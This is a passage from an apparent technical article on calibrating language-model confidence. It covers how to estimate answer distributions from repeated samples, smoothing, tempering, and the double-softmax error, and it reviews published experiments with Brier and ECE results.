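The random errors in the count are unrelated to which answer is true, so this amount adds to the expected Brier score. For a hidden distribution of (0.7, 0.3) and ten answers, it is (1 − 0.58)/10 = 0.042 in the many-answer form, or 0.021 in the single-event form.

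If the hidden distribution π is calibrated, its expected Brier score is 1 − ||π||². Using the raw frequencies from n answers instead multiplies that score by 1 + 1/n. The score doubles with one answer, rises by 10% with ten, and rises by 2% with fifty.

Raw frequencies are also too extreme, for the same reason as the stated probabilities of a judge who makes random errors. Suppose that the hidden probability of "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is perfectly calibrated. Bayes' theorem then gives the true frequencies behind each count:

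| "Yes" answers out of ten | Raw frequency | Events that happen | Temperature that corrects the raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 91.7% | none |
| 9 | 90% | 83.3% | 1.37 |
| 8 | 80% | 75.0% | 1.26 |
| 7 | 70% | 66.7% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 60% | 58.3% | 1.21 |

Frequencies from a small number of answers need some flattening even when the hidden distribution needs none. With fifty answers, much less flattening is needed. A raw 90% then corresponds to 88.5%, and a temperature of only 1.08 makes that correction.

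The confidence in the leading answer has a similar bias, because the leading answer has often come up more frequently than its probability predicts. If the hidden distribution is an even split between two answers, the more common one still makes up an average of 62% of a sample of ten and 56% of a sample of fifty.

Lamb and colleagues varied the number of answers per question from 5 to 25 for one model. Calibration improved with more answers, and most of the gain came by about 10. This fits the formula, in which going from 5 answers to 10 removes half of the sampling loss, and going from 10 to 25 removes only another 30% of the loss at 5 answers.

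Two answers to each question are enough to estimate the hidden distribution's own Brier score, without this sampling loss. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their experimental model generates several tokens at once and can produce samples but not probabilities. In the many-answer form used here, the score for a question starts at 1, rises by 1 if the two answers agree, and falls by 1 for each answer that is right. The average over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score.

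With n answers per question, the equivalent calculation subtracts (1 − ||f||²)/(n − 1) from the Brier score of the raw frequencies. For ten answers split seven to three, that is 0.42/9, or about 0.047. This shows how much of a poor score comes from asking too few times, but it doesn't improve the forecasts.

### Answers that never appear

If a model answers a three-option question ten times and picks the same option each time, the raw frequencies are (1, 0, 0), and tempering at any temperature leaves them unchanged. Such counts are common. When the hidden probability of the top answer is 90%, all ten attempts give that answer 35% of the time, and an answer with a hidden probability of 5% is missing from ten attempts 60% of the time. If a missing answer turns out to be true, the log score of the raw frequencies is infinite.

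The standard repair, called additive smoothing, adds α imaginary answers to each of the K options before calculating the frequencies:

smoothed probability = (n_k + α) / (n + Kα)

where n_k is the number of times option k came up. With α = 1, ten identical answers to a three-option question give (11/13, 1/13, 1/13), or about (0.846, 0.077, 0.077). Tempering now has something to work on, and T = 2 gives about (0.62, 0.19, 0.19).

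Smoothing also corrects the sampling error. For a yes-or-no question, α = 1 turns nine "yes" answers out of ten into 10/12, or 83.3%, which is exactly the corrected figure in the table above. In that example, the hidden distribution has a single-event Brier score of 0.167, and the estimated distributions score as follows:

| Answers per question | Raw frequencies | Smoothed with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
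| 1 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Smoothing here has the same effect as adding two answers to each question, so it matters a lot when a question has one or three answers and very little when it has fifty.

The right α depends on how spread out the hidden distributions usually are. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a question, and is right to, then α = 1 lowers its confidence too much. The choice has a large effect on counts with zeros, as these results for ten identical answers show:

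| α | After smoothing | After smoothing and tempering at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.846, 0.077, 0.077) | (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) |
| 0.5 | (0.913, 0.043, 0.043) | (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) |
| 0.1 | (0.981, 0.010, 0.010) | (0.83, 0.08, 0.08) |
| 0.01 | (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | (0.94, 0.03, 0.03) |

The same ten answers can give the leading option anything from 62% to 94% at the same temperature, depending on α, so anyone who changes α has to fit T again.

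Open questions add a difficulty, because nobody knows K. If there are a hundred conceivable answers and α = 1, an answer given ten times out of ten gets a probability of only 11/110, or 10%. A much smaller α avoids this, as does grouping all unseen answers as "something else".

### Mixing with an even split

Another way to remove zeros is to mix the frequencies with an even split, giving the even split a share λ:

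mixed probability = (1 − λ) f_k + λ/K

Additive smoothing, which adds α to the count for each of K options, is a special case of mixing with the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution's share, λ = Kα/(n + Kα), shrinks as the number of answers, n, grows. For ten answers, three options and α = 1, the share is 3/13, or 23%.

Mixing with a uniform distribution and tempering can both flatten a distribution without changing the order of the answers. Mixing shrinks all the differences between probabilities by the same factor, while tempering shrinks the ratios. For example, tempering (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) at T = 2 gives (0.594, 0.257, 0.149). A mixture with the same top probability gives (0.594, 0.231, 0.175), with a smaller gap between the second and third answers. Mixing makes sense if a model answers some share of questions by guessing, and tempering makes sense if its log-odds are all too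 large by about the same factor. Mixing can't correct underconfidence, because it can only flatten.

When there is only one answer to each question, the raw distribution gives that answer 100%, and the only useful information about confidence is the model's record. If the model is right with frequency a on questions with K options, the observed answer should get probability a. Setting 1 − λ + λ/K equal to a gives

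λ = (1 − a)K / (K − 1)

For a model that is right on 70% of four-option questions, λ is 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.4, and the mixed distribution is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This lowers the expected many-answer Brier score from 0.60 to 0.48. Smoothing the single answer and then tempering it can give the same distribution, so the choice of method doesn't matter in this case. Both methods give every question the same confidence, so the forecasts don't separate easy questions from hard ones, which would require repeated answers.

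### When sampled distributions are calibrated

With enough repeated answers to eliminate sampling error, the estimated distribution may still need tempering, depending on how the model was trained and whether it reasons before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They compared base models, which have had no instruction training, with instruction-trained versions.

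Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on two sets of mathematical questions and two sets of factual ones. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1, enough to keep the sampling loss small. They used the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

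Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. Their size made little difference, and neither did whether they answered in a short phrase or a full sentence. Instruction-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. A comparison of three related versions of a Mistral model suggests that the type of training was the cause. Calibration stayed fairly good after the model learned to imitate example answers, but became much worse after it was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

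Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the mathematical questions. When they reasoned this way, base models were underconfident, and instruction-trained models were underconfident on school word problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems.

The underconfidence arises because wrong attempts give different answers. Suppose 40% of attempts reach the right answer and six different wrong answers get 10% each. Over 50 attempts, the most common answer will almost always be right, but its confidence will be only 40%. Raising that 40% to 95% takes a temperature of about 0.29. Averages of human forecasts can need sharpening for a similar reason.

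Nakkiran and colleagues propose that base models are well calibrated because they are trained to minimise the log score of the next token. Suppose that on certain questions a model gives 70% probability to its leading group of answers but is right on only 60% of them. Making every answer in that group less probable would improve its training score, so training should already have made this change if the network can easily learn it.

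The change is easy only if a language model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The model writes one token at a time, so to make every reply that means "Paris" less probable, it has to start adjusting at the first token. Such a prediction is plausible for the capital of France but not for a long calculation, where the model works out the answer as it writes. The argument also doesn't apply to training that rewards preferred or successful answers, because such training doesn't minimise the log score.

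Only part of this explanation has been fully proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that confidence in the leading group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve the log score. They have weaker theorems and an experiment to support the claims that training finds the easy improvements and that predictable answers make this one easy. In the experiment, they trained small additions to five Qwen base models to predict, from a maths question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so a researcher with access to a model's weights could use it to look for poor calibration on questions nobody has resolved yet.

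Most closed models have had instruction training and reason before they answer, and good calibration broke down under both conditions. Repeated sampling can recover a closed model's answer distribution, but that doesn't justify assuming that T = 1 is right or expecting a correction in a particular direction.

### Asking in different words

Repeated answers to one wording of a question estimate the distribution for that wording, which may differ from the distribution for other wordings. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, suggest spreading the attempts over several paraphrases.

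Varying the wording has a calculable advantage when the aim is to estimate the average over all wordings. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time for half the possible wordings and 50% of the time for the other half, for an average of 70%. Six answers to one randomly chosen wording estimate that average with an expected squared error of 0.068. Of this, 0.040 comes from the choice of wording, and repeating the question can't reduce it. One answer to each of six different wordings lowers the expected squared error to 0.21/6, or 0.035. This takes the same number of answers but also requires writing the paraphrases.

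Cox and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two collections of factual questions and compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six wordings. They report that paraphrasing improved the models' measures of uncertainty without making the answers less accurate. However, they judged them by how well the measures separated right answers from wrong ones. This tests whether confidence ranks the questions well, but not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The distribution estimated from paraphrases may therefore still need tempering, and because it averages several distributions, it may need a different temperature than the distribution for a single wording.

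Asking a model to do the sampling itself, for example by choosing an answer at random in line with its beliefs, is a poor alternative. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models for random numbers from specified distributions, and the results were often far from matching them. Training on synthetic examples cut the typical error by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution absent from the training data, though it sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic. "Calibration" in that paper means matching a requested distribution, so a model could do well on this test and still be badly overconfident about facts.

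### Why raising the sampling temperature is no substitute

Raising the sampling temperature to flatten an overconfident model's answers can fail badly when the model reasons before answering, because the temperature also changes which line of reasoning the model follows.

Suppose that a model takes one of two routes. On 90% of attempts, it takes a route that ends in answer A half the time and in B the other half. On the remaining 10%, it takes a route that ends in A 99% of the time. For simplicity, let the choice of route and the choice of answer each take a single token. Doubling the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 flattens both choices:

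| | Attempts on the route that favours A | Overall probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature 1 | 10% | 0.549 |
| Sampling temperature 2 | 25% | 0.602 |
| Sampling temperature 1, answer distribution tempered at T = 2 | 10% | 0.525 |

Tempering the answer distribution moves A's probability towards 50%, as it should. Raising the sampling temperature moves it further from 50%, because more attempts then take the rarer route, where the answer is almost always A. A higher sampling temperature can also change which answer is most common. If the common route ended in A 44% of the time instead of 50%, B would lead narrowly at a sampling temperature of 1, but A would lead with 58% at a temperature of 2.

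In a similar example from Mattei and Loureiro, a higher sampling temperature makes a model's output less varied. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 51%. After a 0, the second token is 0 with probability 99%.

At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the first token is 1 about 60% of the time. Raising the temperature to 0.5 lowers this to 52%, so more outputs start with 0, after which the ending is almost certain. The entropy of the whole output therefore falls from 1.077 to 1.053 nats, though raising the temperature further eventually increases it. Raising the temperature of the distribution over whole outputs would never lower the entropy, but for real texts this would require a sum over every possible text, so software tempers each token separately.

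High sampling temperatures can also produce nonsense. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, nearly all of which would make no sense in context. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The total probability of those other tokens rises to 2% at a sampling temperature of 1.2, 32% at 1.5 and 91% at 2. An even spread is the worst case, but a chain of reasoning has hundreds or thousands of tokens, so even a small chance of a bad one at each step adds up. Discarding invalid answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a stray token can lead the reasoning to a valid but wrong answer.

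### Experiments with fitted sampling temperatures

Lamb and colleagues tested whether choosing the sampling temperature from data would improve confidence estimates based on repeated answers. They used three instruction-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of short-answer questions. The models answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, but for SQuAD they received a passage containing the answer, which made the questions much easier.

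The researchers fitted one temperature on about 60,000 calibration questions by scoring the model's probability for each token of the correct answers. They fitted several versions and kept the one with the best Brier score on another 2,000 questions. The model then answered each test question ten times without a chain of reasoning. Most of the fitted temperatures were above 1, and the highest was 2.41.

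The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when confidence in its leading answer is the share of the ten answers in the largest group. The Brier scores use the single-event form, where the event is that the leading answer is right. Earlier researchers used fixed settings of 1 and 0.5.

| Questions | Score at 1 | Score at 0.5 | Fitted sampling temperature | Score at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
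| TriviaQA | 0.197 | 0.147 | 1.26 | 0.140 |
| Natural Questions | 0.358 | 0.240 | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.056 | 1.38 | 0.067 |

The fitted temperature gave the best score on the two harder sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the worst on SQuAD. Lamb and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other ways of calculating confidence, most of which also use the probability the model gave to each reply. In all seven versions, the fitted temperature beat a temperature of 1 on the two harder sets and lost to it on SQuAD. The SQuAD losses were between 0.010 and 0.027, which is large relative to a score of about 0.05.

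Underconfidence probably explains at least part of the loss on SQuAD. The Mistral model answered about 94% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence could cause a calibration error of at most about 6 percentage points. Its calibration error was 10.4 points at the fitted temperature, up from 6.0 at a temperature of 1. Unless its accuracy fell a lot, the rest must have come from underconfidence.

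The fitting method may have caused this. A temperature fitted to best predict the exact words of a reference answer reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. Grouping the replies by meaning removes the uncertainty about wording, so the same temperature can be too high for the grouped answers.

The results at a setting of 1 also look odd. The fitted temperatures suggest that the models needed flattening, so a setting of 0.5 should have been worse than 1 on the harder questions, but it was much better. With the Mistral model on TriviaQA, raising the setting from 1 to 1.18 cut the calibration error from 17.5 to 6.4 points, and lowering it to 0.5 cut the error to 6.2. Temperature alone is unlikely to produce such a sharp peak in error at 1, so the runs at that setting may have differed in some other way. It is safer to compare the fitted temperatures with 0.5, which gives smaller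 gains of 0.007 on TriviaQA and 0.040 on Natural Questions.

More elaborate corrections did worse than a single temperature on Natural Questions. The single temperature scored 0.200, a separate temperature for each token scored 0.235, and a separate adjustment for every word in the vocabulary scored 0.242. Lamb and colleagues think the per-token method adapted to common filler words, which improved its training score but had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

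Changing the sampling temperature improved the ranking of questions by confidence, which tempering the finished distribution can't do when there are only two answers. For the Qwen model on SQuAD, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with less varied replies than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 67% at a temperature of 0.5 to 78% at the fitted temperature.

A likely reason is that ten answers are too few to distinguish between high probabilities. Suppose that the hidden probability of the top answer is 99.9% on one question and 95% on another, and that each answer is a single token. At a sampling temperature of 1, all ten answers agree 99% of the time on the first question and 60% of the time on the second, so the top answer's frequency is often 100% on both. At a temperature of 2, they all agree 73% and 13% of the time, which makes the two questions much easier to tell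 apart. The frequencies at this temperature estimate the flattened distribution, so they may need sharpening afterwards.

### Sharpening from samples alone

One can sharpen a hidden distribution exactly, without estimating any probabilities, by drawing n independent answers, keeping the result only if they all agree, and otherwise starting again. The chance that all n answers are k is π_k^n, so the accepted answers occur in proportion to π_k^n, which is tempering at T = 1/n. With a hidden distribution of (0.7, 0.3) over answers A and B and n = 2, both draws give A 49% of the time and B 9% of the time, so A makes up 84% of the accepted answers.

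Shao and colleagues extend this to every temperature between 0 and 1. For an exponent of 1.5, the procedure draws a candidate answer and keeps drawing until another answer matches it, in which case it accepts the candidate, or until it gives up and starts again with a new candidate. It gives up with probability 0.5 after the first mismatch, 0.5/2 after the second, 0.5/3 after the third, and so on. The chance of accepting a candidate with hidden probability π_k before giving up is exactly π_k^0.5. Since the chance of drawing that candidate is π_k, the accepted answers follow a distribution proportional to π_k^1.5.

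Moderate sharpening takes few attempts when there are few possible answers. For the distribution (0.7, 0.3), each accepted answer takes about 3.2 attempts at an exponent of 1.5 and 3.4 at an exponent of 2. At an exponent of 10 (T = 0.1), it takes about 354, because ten attempts seldom all agree. Sharpening can also take many attempts just below T = 1 if there are very many possible answers.

For low temperatures, Shao and colleagues suggest drawing one large batch of answers and counting the sets of identical answers within it. At T = 0.5, these sets are pairs. If A comes up three times in ten answers, B twice and five other answers once each, A has three matching pairs and B has one, so A gets 75% and B gets 25%. Squaring the raw frequencies and rescaling would give A only 50%, because the five answers that came up once keep some probability. Counting pairs approaches the correct distribution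 as the batch grows but is biased for small batches. It also gives no probability to an answer that came up only once, so a forecaster would still have to smooth the result.

The theorem on exact sharpening covers only temperatures below 1. Sharpening favours repeated answers, whereas flattening has to give more probability to rare answers, including some that no attempt has produced. Correcting an overconfident model therefore requires the longer procedure of counting its answers, smoothing the counts and then tempering the result.

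## Experiments on the probabilities a model states

A closed model that returns no probabilities can still write them out when asked. A single reply can contain a whole answer distribution, while estimating one by counting repeated answers takes ten replies or more. But the written probabilities need not match the model's hidden distribution or its accuracy, so only experiments can show how useful they are.

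### Asking for a full distribution

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked three models for distributions over fixed lists of labels. They gave each model the list and asked for the best label and a confidence between 0 and 1, then for the probabilities of all the labels in a machine-readable format. For a message from someone who felt sad, one reply gave 80% to sadness, 5% each to joy, love, anger and fear, and 0% to surprise.

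Most studies ask only for the model's confidence in its top answer, but tempering requires the full distribution because the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If a model states 70% for one of four options and the other three share the remaining 30% equally, tempering at T = 2 lowers the 70% to 47%. If the other three are combined into a single "wrong" answer, the same temperature lowers it only to 60%. Combining them also raises a stated 25%, which is the correct confidence for a random guess among four options, to 37%.

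Open questions have no fixed list of answers, so researchers ask for the model's best few guesses with a probability for each, or add a catch-all option. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested a prompt with the catch-all option "None of the above" and an instruction that the probabilities sum to one. Removing the option made the results much worse, especially for smaller models, and removing the instruction harmed calibration. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards with a program sometimes gave even better calibration, but only on hard questions.

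*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which asking a model for a distribution instead of a single confidence lowered the Brier score and ECE on several datasets but raised both for the small model Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

### Common faults in the numbers

Stated probabilities are usually round. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the next-token probabilities of two large open models as they wrote a confidence from 0 to 100. Multiples of five received 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. On a scale from 0 to 20, their shares fell to 67% and 70%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the probabilities their models stated were multiples of 0.1. Tempering gives every 90% forecast the same new value, so it can't recover distinctions that rounding has removed.

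Many of the round numbers are close to certainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Tempering leaves a stated 0% or 100% unchanged, so a stated 0% needs the same correction as an answer that never appears in a sample.

The probabilities may also fail to sum to one. The two Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested gave correct totals more than 95% of the time with two or six labels, and less often with 60. The open model Mixtral did so 75%, 74% and 58% of the time on the three tasks. Tempering divides by the total, so even at T = 1 it turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The new probabilities sum to one, but an original total below one might mean that the model assigned some probability to an answer outside the list.

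When a model is asked about each answer separately, its stated probabilities add up to a total even further from 100%. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), models wrote plausible alternatives to an answer and then gave those alternatives high confidence on average too. If a model states 90%, 70% and 60% for three incompatible answers, rescaling them to total 100% lowers the 90% to 41%.

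Small changes in wording also affect the probabilities a model states. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each answer fixed and asked two models for their confidence in equivalent ways, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated probability moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude 3 for two decimal places instead of one, its probability that a film review was positive fell from 90% to 15% for two reviews. When they changed the order of six emotion labels, the fitted temperature also changed. It was 0.83 for the original order and averaged 0.96 over five orders, so the temperature needs to be fitted again for a new prompt.

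Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a more serious inconsistency in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass. The pairwise rank correlations between these three measures were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering had a positive expected score when the probability of being right was above two-thirds. The models still passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of at least 90%.

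### How well calibrated the numbers are

Early tests found severe overconfidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eight datasets and found that most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Average ECE was 52% for GPT-3, 38% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% on every question. Its ECE was only 6.4%, but its stated confidences did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and tempering at any temperature would have left them all at 100%.

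Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was right. A human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question. The table gives seven of the results, with single-event Brier scores:

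| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so it would need sharpening. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was extremely overconfident, and stating 50% every time would have lowered its Brier score to 0.25. Its confidence was also almost unrelated to its accuracy, and flattening can't improve that relationship. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and states 25%.

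The questions were chosen to expose particular faults, so a temperature fitted to them may not suit ordinary questions or forecasts of future events, where a model may hedge. The scores also include refusals, mostly over copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer and assigned it a probability of 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so part of its score comes from these replacements.

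Fitting one temperature can remove most of the calibration error. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, asked three GPT-4.1 models how likely their answers were to be right and chose the temperature T that gave the lowest ECE. For the largest model, ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.322 to 0.016. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it fell only from 0.325 to 0.183. One possible reason is that tempering the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" can't take a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model states 90% and is right 40% of the time, even unlimited flattening only lowers its confidence to 50%, which is still 10 points too high. The study gives no Brier scores.

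*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) split the Brier scores of two reasoning models into components. The models were overconfident, so their stated confidence had a high calibration loss. It also had low resolution, which tempering can't raise.

### The double-softmax error

Standard software for temperature scaling expects logits, which it divides by T and passes through the softmax. If someone enters stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the software treats them as logits, and at T = 1 it returns

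e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1) = 0.69

With two answers, the softmax flattens a stated probability of 90% to 69% before any tempering. Wang and colleagues prove that with K answers, no probability can exceed e/(K − 1 + e) at T = 1. This limit is 73% for two answers and 4.4% for 60, even if the model stated 100%.

Because the softmax flattens too much, the fitted temperature has to sharpen the result again. Suppose the model is right on 75% of the questions where it states 90%. It is overconfident, and tempering at T = 2 corrects it. With the error, the temperature that gives 75% is 0.73, which looks like a correction for underconfidence. The two procedures agree at 90% but differ elsewhere:

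| Stated probability | Softmax of stated probabilities, T = 1 | Softmax of stated probabilities, T = 0.73 | Tempering, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.0% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 99% | 72.7% | 79.3% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 79.8% | 100% |

Taking the logarithms of the stated probabilities before applying the softmax fixes the error, because the softmax of log(q_k)/T is the tempering formula. Wang and colleagues call this the "invert softmax trick". They add one billionth to every probability first, since zero has no logarithm.

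They tested the repair on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, short messages with one of six emotions, and requests to a voice assistant with one of 60 purposes. Wang and colleagues chose each temperature on separate questions, by log score or ECE. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0:

| Task | Model | T | ECE before → after | Log score before → after | Log score with the double softmax |
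|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Claude 2 | 1.12 | 3.7% → 3.1% | 0.260 → 0.244 | 0.224 |
| Film reviews | Claude 3 | 0.64 | 5.2% → 1.0% | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Film reviews | Mixtral | 1.39 | 3.4% → 1.8% | 0.334 → 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Emotions | Claude 2 | 1.26 | 7.1% → 3.3% | 1.505 → 1.450 | 1.330 |
| Emotions | Claude 3 | 0.83 | 7.8% → 3.9% | 2.106 → 2.301 | 1.319 |
| Emotions | Mixtral | 1.75 | 16.9% → 4.9% | 2.637 → 1.979 | 1.354 |
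| Requests | Claude 2 | 1.53 | 14.5% → 7.2% | 3.205 → 2.301 | 1.539 |
| Requests | Claude 3 | 1.67 | 11.1% → 7.8% | 2.762 → 1.806 | 1.185 |
| Requests | Mixtral | 1.65 | 15.3% → 10.0% | 3.374 → 2.458 | 1.738 |

The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of the same questions. On film reviews, the two Claude models needed corrections in opposite directions, although their accuracy was similar. Mixtral was overconfident on these reviews and needed T = 1.39, but with the double softmax its fitted temperature was 0.31.

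For Claude 3 on emotions, tempering halved ECE but worsened the log score. The same happened on a smaller scale at a sampling temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues probably chose the tempering temperatures by ECE, because a temperature chosen by the log score would be unlikely to worsen it this much on similar questions. Stated probabilities of zero may explain why the log score worsened so much. When the true label has a stated probability of zero, the added billionth makes the penalty about 20.7, and sharpening at T = 0.83 raises it to 25.

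Such penalties can dominate the average log score. An even split over six emotions scores 1.79, which is better than Claude 3 or Mixtral scored before or after tempering, even though both models chose the right emotion more than half the time. Giving the true emotion a probability of zero on only one question in ten would add 2.1 to the average.

This also helps explain an awkward result in the last column, where the double softmax has the better log score in all nine cases. It also has the lower ECE in five of them. Wang and colleagues reply that it is still an incorrect calibration procedure, because its temperatures contradict the usual meaning of overconfidence and underconfidence. That is a good reason not to interpret such a temperature or use it in the tempering formula, but it doesn't show that the resulting forecasts are bad. With a fitted temperature, the double softmax is a different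 one-parameter correction that keeps the answers in the same order and limits how confident any forecast can be.

The study reports no Brier scores, so it doesn't settle which procedure gives the better score. The log score is a poor guide to the Brier score here, as Mixtral's forecasts on film reviews show. At T = 0.31, the double softmax lowers a stated 100% to 96.2%. If the answer is wrong, this cuts the log penalty from about 15 to 3.3, but the single-event Brier penalty only from 1 to 0.93. The change improves the Brier score on these forecasts of 100% if more than about 2% of them are wrong. At the same temperature, the double softmax raises a stated 90% to 93%, whereas proper tempering lowers it to 83%. A fair test would repair the zeros before tempering and then compare Brier scores.

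### Stated probabilities against repeated answers

The probability a model states for an answer can differ greatly from how often it gives that answer when asked repeatedly. A model may give the same wrong answer on every attempt, a frequency of 100%, but state a probability of 60% for it. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between raw stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers in the small Qwen models. Stated probabilities are therefore a poor way to estimate these models' hidden distributions, though they could still be useful forecasts.

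Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, made the most direct comparison by tempering both. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and the science set SciQ, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For the stated probabilities, the model gave one or more guesses with a probability for each, and the likeliest guess became its answer. For the frequencies, they took the most common of ten answers. They fitted T by the log score on a fifth of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The table gives single-event Brier scores after tempering, using the prompt that asked for two guesses:

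| Model | TriviaQA: stated, repeated | SciQ: stated, repeated | TruthfulQA: stated, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.139, 0.142 | 0.201, 0.223 | 0.252, 0.345 |
| GPT-4 | 0.084, 0.077 | 0.185, 0.186 | 0.228, 0.362 |
| Claude 1 | 0.158, 0.117 | 0.225, 0.195 | 0.197, 0.335 |
| Claude 2 | 0.133, 0.137 | 0.211, 0.237 | 0.223, 0.405 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.194, 0.156 | 0.230, 0.243 | 0.227, 0.396 |

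The stated probabilities scored better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on TruthfulQA. Part of that advantage may come from the treatment of unanimous answers. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a high temperature can bring any frequency below 100% close to 50%. The frequencies of repeated answers still scored between 0.335 and 0.405 on TruthfulQA, so many of them were probably exactly 100%, which tempering can't change. Smoothing the counts might have narrowed the gap, but Tian and colleagues don't describe doing so. The two methods can also choose different answers, so their scores don't always concern the same event.

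Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They recalibrated both signals on separate questions and compared them on 842 test questions, using the verbal labels for stated confidence and ten answers for agreement:

| | ECE | Calibration loss | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

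Agreement among repeated answers had a worse ECE than stated confidence but twice the resolution, so its Brier score was better. Removing the remaining calibration loss from stated confidence would lower its Brier score only to about 0.170. Repeated answers were clearly the better input to tempering in these models, but the models had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may state more informative probabilities.

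Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions, without tempering. For DeepSeek, the stated probability had a Brier score of 0.042, against 0.057 for the share of three further answers that matched the first. For Sonnet, the scores were 0.049 and 0.148. Sonnet's eight wrong answers could account for at most 0.081 of the 0.148. The rest must come from right answers that the further answers didn't all match. Some of those further answers may have differed only in wording, since a program compared the text. Sonnet's agreement frequencies would have needed sharpening, and three answers are too few for a fair test of repeated sampling.

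A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which sampling more answers can't fix. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes in all three further answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found questions in a difficult science test on which every repeated run chose the same wrong letter. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions, so anyone sampling answers to multiple-choice questions should vary the order of the options.

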